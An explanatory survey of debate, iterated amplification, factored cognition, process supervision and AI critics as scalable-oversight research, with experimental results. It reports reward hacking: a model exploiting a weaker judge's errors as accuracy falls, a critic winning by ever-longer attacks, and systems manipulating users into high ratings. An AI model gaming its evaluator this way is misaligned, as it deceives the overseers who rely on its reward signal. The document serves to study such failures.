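# What Debate and Iterated Amplification Research Contributed to Other AI Alignment Work

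## Debate, iterated amplification and the problem of judging work one cannot check

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner, and training rewards winning. In iterated amplification, a person tackles a hard question with AI assistants, a new model learns to imitate the answers of that whole team, and the new model becomes the assistant for the next round. Both belong to scalable oversight, the part of AI alignment that looks for ways to keep human supervision reliable when an AI's work is too hard or too long for people to check directly. (Alignment is the wider effort to make AI systems do what people mean them to do.)

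As of December 2026, no leading AI company is publicly known to train its main models with either debate or iterated amplification in full. But the research produced problems, definitions and experimental results, and other alignment researchers have used some of them for their own purposes.

### Why training on approval breaks down

A learning system needs some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car drove well. But nobody can demonstrate good economic policy on demand, or take in enough of a large computer network to judge whether an AI is defending it properly. Economic growth could be measured after several years, but feedback that slow is very hard to learn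 from. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes a similar distinction. People can do some tasks themselves, and can recognise good performance on others they could never do, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws can be too subtle for them to spot.

Developers who cannot check a system's work directly tend to use something they can measure instead. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may correlate well enough until training optimizes strongly for user ratings. The system may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

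In 2018 this was mostly a forecast. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, and its only task reward came from the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The weaker model could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement in this training run. Reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit errors in whatever assigns the reward. The decline was visible because the problems had known answers. On a task without them, the developers would have seen only the rising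 reward, with no way to tell when to stop.

Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the debate paper and now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, described the same effect in Go in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad player, because it learns moves that work against that opponent and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur, said he got worse in the same way after playing too many handicap games against weak players.

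### The debate game

Debate tries to help the judge by giving every answer an opponent with a motive to attack it. The basic protocol of Irving and colleagues has five parts:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. An instruction might be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
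5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that might change the judge's mind. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because switching concedes that Bali beat her first answer.

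The judge in this example never considers all the beaches, fares and climates that bear on the choice. These form a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path down it. If both players are strong, each steers the debate towards the other's weakest point, so the path gives evidence about the whole tree. The judge has to decide only the point where the path ends. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

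The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that ordinary training methods can find that strategy, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures. They also hope, by analogy with complexity theory, that a judge with modest computing power could supervise agents exponentially smarter than itself, provided that both debaters play perfectly.

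The paper's own evidence comes from a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to support rival labels, the honest player won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one false label in advance. Without that commitment, the honest player's win rate in the six-pixel game dropped to 74.4%. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. A debater using language can make things up, so the experiment tests selective evidence but not fabrication.

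Irving and colleagues acknowledged several ways debate could fail. Judges may believe whatever they already wanted to hear, and some arguments may need concepts the judge does not have. They also admitted that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Part of their answer was that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool its reward function, whereas debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the deception. They said they had only a proposal for debate in natural language.

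### Iterated amplification and the tree of consultations

Amplification starts from a different kind of help. Take the task of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A model that imitates human judgements of the designs will inherit their mistakes, and a model that learns from real outcomes has to wait about ten years for each data point. Christiano and colleagues propose that the person break the question up. Call the person H and the current model X. One round goes like this:

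1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it, such as which design costs less overall.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H asks several more, and each can depend on the earlier answers.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that final answer directly, from the question alone. This step is distillation: one fast model learns to reproduce the output of a slower system.
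5. The next round begins with the improved X.

A second model learns to imitate the human, H, so that H does not have to help answer every question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The basic form of the scheme repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

At first X answers at random, so H works more or less alone. X learns to copy H's simplest answers, which H can then use to answer slightly harder questions. X learns these too, and the process repeats, with the answers X is trained to copy improving as X does. The team does not have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. No outside reward function defines a good answer. Deciding whether a cheaper transit line is worth more frequent delays, for example,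 takes a value judgement, and X is supposed to learn such judgements from how H combines X's answers. Showing that X stays trustworthy over many rounds requires a separate argument, by induction from each round to the next.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A model trained by amplification learned them almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, but used roughly twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. So the training loop can be stable and need few demonstrations. But a hard-coded algorithm split the problems in place of a human, and the researchers state that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

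The loop is meant to approximate an ideal that Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (first posted in January 2016; posted on LessWrong as paulfchristiano, 2018). In his example, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It can be defined by depth, where HCH₀ is Hugh answering alone and HCHₙ is Hugh answering with access to HCHₙ₋₁. Full HCH is the tree with no limit on depth.

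Nobody can run this, but Christiano offered it as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". One reader asked where the recursion stops, since if Hugh always passes his question along unchanged, nobody ever answers it. Another reader, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only what is too complicated, as a mathematician reduces a conjecture to lemmas and the lemmas to smaller lemmas. Another objection was that more than one machine fits the definition, including one whose answer brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work. He was also asked what a limited tree could do, with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day for each person to think. That tree contains about 1.1 billion Hughs. Christiano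 guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, but said that most people were less optimistic.

HCH also shows how closely the two schemes are related. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that amplification trains a model to imitate ever deeper trees of questions and subquestions, while debate checks such a tree by following one path down to something a person can verify. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. In OpenAI's post on amplification, Christiano and Amodei said they had explored all of these methods only "in a preliminary way" and were working on scaling them up.

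### What the laboratories use in 2026

In August 2026, Irving gave 80,000 Hours his rough guess at how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to align much stronger systems. He said each has some version of the same mixture of character training, which tries to give a model generally good dispositions, "some version of scalable oversight", and a lot of monitoring. By scalable oversight he meant that models help to supervise models as they get stronger. He said the labs do this by "empirical hill-climbing", trying variants and keeping what seems to work. He also believes that since OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, labs have trained models against a model's critique of their results. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and later for the UK government's AI Security Institute, so his guess is informed, but he was not at a lab in those years and says he does not know for certain. If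 he is right, the practice is like debate in that it uses one model to find fault with another's work, though it need not involve two trained opponents. Nothing in his account suggests a tree of human-led subquestions.

Other sources are consistent with this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes current training after the initial stage as often relying on human or AI feedback, and presents debate as a different way to produce the reward labels. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. These methods measure a finished or partly trained model and don't show how OpenAI trains it. Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel reports Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks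 and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Labs publish little about how they train their models, so they could be using debate or iterated amplification privately.

Debate is a research project at a leading lab. Kenton and colleagues ran their mathematics experiment again with a critic added. One model played both the solver and the critic; if the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic got 1 − r. Peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than without the critic, which closed roughly 45% of the gap to a model trained on the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every game because the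 judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. Their longest games had three turns. Irving says that models' accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns of this sort of exchange, so the long debates that the 2018 theory relies on remain mostly hypothetical. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue from debate training that a system is safe, and describes the remaining gaps and the research needed to close them.

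### When an idea has carried over

If hardly anyone deploys debate or amplification, the case for the research has to rest on its influence on other work, which is easy to overestimate. An idea counts as carried over only if debate or amplification research stated it early, someone later used it with a different aim, and there is a documented link between the two, such as a citation, a shared author or an acknowledgement. Such a link shows how the idea spread, but it isn't enough to establish who deserves credit for it.

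A shared term is the weakest evidence that other work borrowed from debate research. Kenton and colleagues note a body of work on debate between language models that lies outside scalable oversight, and the name alone does not show that this work grew out of alignment research.

A problem is a more valuable contribution than an answer, because later researchers can take it up or plan around it whether or not they use anyone's answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on failures that public benchmarks can already measure. They explain this choice by contrasting these failures with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. One of their examples is eliciting a model's latent knowledge (information that it has and uses but does not report), for which they cite a 2021 report that Christiano co-wrote.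 The paper draws explicitly on this earlier problem and has a different aim, but it uses the problem only as an example of the kind of task it does not study.

Later work borrows a result when it depends on an earlier theorem or measurement being correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cites and depends on the 2018 finding about which questions a debate can settle, and argues that any study of scalable oversight should put learning at its centre. But it has the same goal as Irving and colleagues, to supervise an AI that can compute things its judge cannot, so it fails the second condition and belongs to the continuing history of debate itself.

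## Factored cognition, or splitting hard questions into small ones

Iterated amplification only works if people can split hard questions into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues left open whether people can do this in 2018, because an algorithm did the splitting in their experiments. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that hard thinking can be split up in this way. Andreas Stuhlmüller presented it in 2018 at Ought, a nonprofit research group that Christiano helped fund, and Ought spent about two years testing it with human volunteers.

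### What the hypothesis claims

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a tree much like HCH, in which each person has only 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The hypothesis is that a big enough tree could do sophisticated thinking through "many small and mostly independent tasks", even if nobody sees the whole problem.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans give a fuller version of the hypothesis, which is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained, interpretable subtasks that are easier than the original. A cognitive task is one whose goal is to provide information or answer a question. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many complex tasks can be split this way. Many obviously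 can, but amplification requires that nearly all the important ones can. The resulting system also has to compete with AI systems that learn in other ways, or developers will use those instead.

Factored cognition differs from ordinary teamwork in requiring subtasks to be self-contained. The people who design an electric car also divide up the work, and few of them understand all of it, but they know they are building a car, can ask each other questions, and get better at the job over the years. A worker on a factored physics problem need not know that it involves physics, and leaves after a few minutes. The requirement is this strict because it is much easier to collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years, so a model has a better chance of learning to imitate the shorter work. It also lets an overseer read everything the worker saw.

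Some questions split very well. One example in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) is how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. One person estimates the frog's volume, another estimates the volume of one of its cells, and a third divides the first number by the second. The person estimating the cell's volume doesn't need to know why anyone wants the number, and someone else could check any step without seeing the others.

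### Ought's first experiments

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A web app showed each person one piece of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought (2018) wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and suspected that the 90-second limit had made people frantic.

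The relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, was looser. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, had the original idea. The 103 volunteers were programmers who worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that need both some mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

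Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem, but this time was spread very unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 players, who made real progress but never found a one-line bug, probably because a ten-minute turn was too short to understand that much code. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

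Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working alone. They did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and some of the volunteers could not have solved the puzzles by themselves, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure came from splitting the work.

### Tacit knowledge, and splitting the checking instead

The relay players' trouble points to a more general objection, that much of what experts know is tacit. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has worked through dozens of easier problems and picked up a sense of which approaches look promising, which they can't write down for a stranger who has ten minutes. A doctor may recognise a rare disease from the combination of a patient's walk and a remark about sleep. If one worker gets only the walk and another only the remark, neither has any reason to think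 of the disease.

The best reply is to split up only the checking of answers and leave experts to produce them as they normally would. Ought switched to this approach, called factored evaluation, in March 2019. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, even by intuition, people should use those answers and divide up the work of checking them. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. Ought also switched because splitting up any task of interesting complexity had required enormous trees of subtasks, and because comparing answers gives a learning system a reward, whereas human demonstrations only show it one acceptable way to behave.

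This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the reasons for an answer can be split into pieces even when the thinking that produced it can't. If the doctor can only say that the patient looked wrong, isolated checkers have no reasons to check.

Ought's 2019 experiments used music album reviews. The judge had to work out what a critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and the other trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge under the same rules. One tree of questions ran for more than two months and produced 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, which brought the procedure very close to debate. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown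 that factored evaluation worked reliably.

The most careful test came next. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. Staff who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. They backed the claim with a few subclaims and short quotations, and a second reader picked out quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step did. (This rule assumes that a bad argument contains a step that looks bad, and debate researchers later met long arguments whose flaw nobody could find.)

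| What the argument contained | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The procedure rarely accepted a false claim, which was what Ought cared about most, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures make the procedure look better than it was, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. With two other settings, accuracy on the deepest arguments was 59% and 55%. Ought also could not show that the third row was really better than the second. This matters more than the exact percentages, because the case for factored cognition depends on deeper trees being able to settle harder questions.

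### A question that doesn't split

Some of the mistakes came from carelessness or badly written claims, but others came from splitting up the question. Take the question of whether a critic liked a film about a woman named Ruth. In one paragraph of the review, Ruth has to deal with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck spewing smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. If a different judge reads about each incident, each can report only that something unpleasant happens to Ruth. The person who combines the reports learns only that the film contains several unpleasant incidents, which is also true of many bad films. But anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the critic sympathises with Ruth and thinks the film is good.

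Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better, but it isn't obvious that they would. The critic's opinion comes through in how the sentences sound together, and the first split loses that. Giving one person the whole paragraph would preserve it, but then that piece is no longer small, and in other reviews the relevant context was spread over about 5,000 characters. Ought described short quotations that made a false claim look more than 60% likely to a reader who saw nothing else, and less than 10% likely to a reader of the full review. A 200-character rebuttal often couldn't correct the false impression.

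None of this refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, because Ought's trees were tiny compared with the tree of Hughs in Christiano's hopeful guess. But no affordable experiment on people could have refuted it either.

### Summarising whole books

In the next large test, a machine did most of the work. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Christiano helped manage the project, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang had both helped Ought with its earlier experiments, and the paper describes its method as a specific form of iterated amplification.

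The model could process only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, so a fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised the summaries, repeating this until one was left. Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. At the higher levels, they judged each summary against the summaries it was based on instead of the book. The researchers estimated that each data point would otherwise have cost over 50 times as much.

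Two people then read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, scores that some human summaries also got. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage of the book's text and reported a proposal of marriage, even though the researchers had relaxed the rules of factored cognition by also showing it summaries of earlier sections. Mystery novels are harder to summarize this way, since a detail that looks trivial in chapter two may matter in the last chapter.

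Errors also accumulated, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any individual step. If n steps each succeed independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ, so a hundred steps that are each 99% reliable all succeed only about 37% of the time. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* reports the same pattern for GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. Working in steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% with one level of nesting, but only from 1.6% to 17% with three.

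Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into chunks to fit. But Wu and colleagues split books mainly because the human supervisor hadn't read them, and that reason still applies.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

By 2022 Ought was arguing more broadly for process supervision, which means rewarding a system for good steps instead of good results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, without having to watch earlier copies succeed or fail. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that trust in AI should have the same basis. Supervising the process would help on tasks such as long-range policy, where results arrive too late to learn from, and it would give a system no outcome measure to game. It requires splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves,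 as in factored cognition. Ought also conceded that outcome-based methods had kept winning in machine learning, and that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric.

Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The team included Jon Uesato, whom Ought had thanked, and Geoffrey Irving. They found that feedback on final answers was enough to get correct answers and needed fewer labels, but that getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. Their rule of thumb was to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and to reward the process elsewhere.

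OpenAI's best-known work on the idea is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). Verifiers, which are models that score other models' solutions, had usually been trained on whether the final answer was right. That also rewards them for trusting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step instead, and trained the verifier to predict the marks. They tested verifiers by having them pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. In a controlled comparison, where a large step-trained model stood in for the human markers, step-level training beat both kinds of outcome training at every amount of data. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports a best score of 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that step-level training gained about 8% over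 outcome training but required significant human labour.

This is a weaker case of influence than the book summaries. The documented link is Uesato's paper, which OpenAI cites in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. OpenAI used only half of the idea, since one model writes the whole solution with everything in view and only the feedback is given step by step. The result therefore shows that judging steps can help, but not that isolated workers can do hard mathematics. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would generalise beyond maths.

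Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now learn mathematics and code mainly from final answers that a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if the verifier accepts the answer, and the process reward as the sum of the rewards for each step. The outcome reward is easy to collect but doesn't show which step went wrong. The process reward gives more feedback, but it is harder to collect and easier to hack if the step scores are badly specified. Step labels turned out not to be necessary for strong performance in mathematics, much as Ought had feared. Step-level feedback is still useful for tasks with no reliable answer key, as Uesato and colleagues' rule would suggest, and for checking work after training. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), for example, cites Lightman and colleagues in support of a separate checker that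 reviews intermediate arithmetic and the sources of citations without seeing the right answers.

The safety version of the argument has continued separately. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces it through the writer Holden Karnofsky to Ought and to Christiano, Karnofsky's main source. A 2025 update to the essay gives the idea's newer name, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", or MONA. Under MONA, the system learns to take steps that an overseer approves of in advance, and gets no reward for their later results.

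### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic applied factored cognition to a quite different problem. The reasoning a model writes out may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked whether splitting the question would help. They cite both Stuhlmüller's hypothesis and the amplification paper.

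"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one condition the model reasoned step by step, and in another it wrote and answered subquestions in a single context. In the fully factored condition it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then used those answers to choose a final one. To see whether the model relied on its written reasoning, the researchers planted mistakes in it and counted how often the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer, to see how far the model would follow the suggestion without acknowledging it.

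| | Usual reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the improvement on planted mistakes came from using subquestions at all. Resistance to the wrong suggestion came entirely from answering them in separate contexts, since answering them in a single context did worse than ordinary reasoning. This makes sense because a copy of the model that never sees the suggestion can't defer to it. But isolation only keeps out influences in the prompt, so a bias the model acquired in training would still be present in every context.

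Using separate contexts lowered accuracy. The model already scored 79.7% with examples that contained no written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. In a second test of bias, where every worked example had the answer "A", the methods hardly differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also had no direct access to the model's real reasoning and tested only one model, from before reasoning models existed. Still, this is a clear case of an idea carrying over. They took a hypothesis about whether small tasks could add up to hard thinking and used it to study whether a model's written reasoning matches its real reasoning.

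### Who does the splitting

In most of these successes, people did much of the splitting. An algorithm split up the books. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model generated its own subquestions, but it worked from 14 carefully edited examples, and some of its subquestions still made no sense out of context. Because splitting a task is itself a task, Ought had hoped that AI systems would eventually take it over.

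*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) offers some evidence on how well splitting works for small models, though it studies doing tasks rather than checking them. When the tasks weren't split, a model with half a billion parameters failed mostly because it couldn't write a well-formed instruction; 51 of 88 attempts contained no readable operation. When the surrounding program supplied most of the instruction and left the model small choices, the model's average output per call fell from 1,385 tokens to 26. A full run took 11 seconds instead of 92, even though it made 41 calls instead of 31. The one task that didn't split was producing the labels that the rest of the split depends on. A person had written those beforehand.

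## Written criticism as help for judges, and how such help is tested

Splitting up a question helps judges by giving each one less to think about. Another way to help a judge is to list what may be wrong with an answer. This amounts to a debate with a single turn. One model answers, another model (or a second copy of the same one) points out flaws, and a judge reads the criticism before deciding. The model that answered cannot reply.

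Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, call the simplest version two-step debate, in which the judge accepts an answer only if the critique of it fails. The judge checks one specific complaint, which is often much easier than searching the whole answer for flaws. For example, confirming that a program crashes on an empty file takes less skill than thinking to try an empty file. In an idealised model from complexity theory, a judge working alone can settle questions whose right answers are easy to verify. With a perfect critic, the judge can also settle whether there is an answer with no valid objection, and each further turn of debate extends the range of questions again.

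### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. Labellers with help found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to make hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers to be valid, against 73% from unassisted ones, so the labellers were not just accepting the model's critiques.

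Many of the extra flaws were minor, though. A person can also evaluate one of these summaries unaided in about ten minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that people can't judge at all.

Saunders and colleagues also tested two-step debate on pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. They compared two ways for a model to pick the honest one. It could estimate directly whether people would find a flaw in each summary, or it could write several critiques and go by the one it rated most helpful. Writing more critiques improved the second method, but it never did as well as the first. On this task, simple two-step debate would probably have given a worse training signal than ordinary human feedback. The researchers point out that their labellers' mistakes may have come from occasional carelessness, which averages out over enough data. Debate should help more when people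 are wrong in a consistent direction.

### Detecting a flaw and saying what it is

A critic helps only with the flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model:

- **Generation (G):** producing an answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** telling whether an answer is flawed.
- **Critique (C):** saying what the flaw is, in words that a person can check.

To put these on one scale, they had the model write two answers and measured the quality of the selected one. G is the average quality with no selection. For D, the selected answer is the one the model rates as less likely to have a flaw. For C, the model criticises both answers and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism. One measure of quality is how often the selected answer beats a random pick from the same two, with a tie counting as half a win. G is then 50% by definition.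 Perfect selection scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is also the better answer, which is a tie, and the other half the selected answer wins.

The difference between D and C matters most for oversight. If D is higher, the model can identify some answers as bad without giving people a usable reason. The judge then approves those answers, and training on the judge's verdicts rewards flaws that the model could detect. If C matched D, people would hear about every flaw the model could detect, though they would still miss the others.

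D was higher than C on the summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, while C was higher on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions. C can be higher because it gets outside help from the checker, which throws out the model's bad guesses at flaws. On the summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so there was no sign that bigger models would close it. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concluded that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

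That is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller who makes more mistakes, and predict a flaw on that basis. The prediction would be justified even though the model had identified no particular flaw, so better critique training would have nothing to bring out. A gap between D and C is therefore a reason to look for unstated knowledge, but not proof of it. Better critique training also can't help with flaws that no critic can locate, a problem that debate researchers had already reported in 2020.

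### A critic for ChatGPT's code

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, worked on real data from ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained this model, from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and then rank critiques of the altered code. When the contractors had no known bug to check critiques against, they agreed less about which critiques were good, and the resulting critics were worse.

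The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem.

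CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. In a full debate, the model that wrote the code could reply that the bug isn't there, but with only one critique, the judge has to work this out alone. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a single critique may be substantially weaker than debate. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself, with fewer false alarms.

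McAleese and colleagues did not measure whether a model trained on the improved ratings would write better code. They considered that experiment too expensive and assumed that better ratings would lead to a better model. They also noted that a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent biases of its own, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Graders in current training

In much of the research from 2025 and 2026, no person reads the criticism. A model grades each answer, and the grade becomes the training reward. The grader usually works from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

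r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s_k is the grader's score on criterion k and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Of the 19 methods in their main table, 17 carry dates of 2025 or 2026. The appeal is clear from the title of one much-cited example, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), whose subtitle promises reinforcement learning "beyond verifiable domains", meaning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

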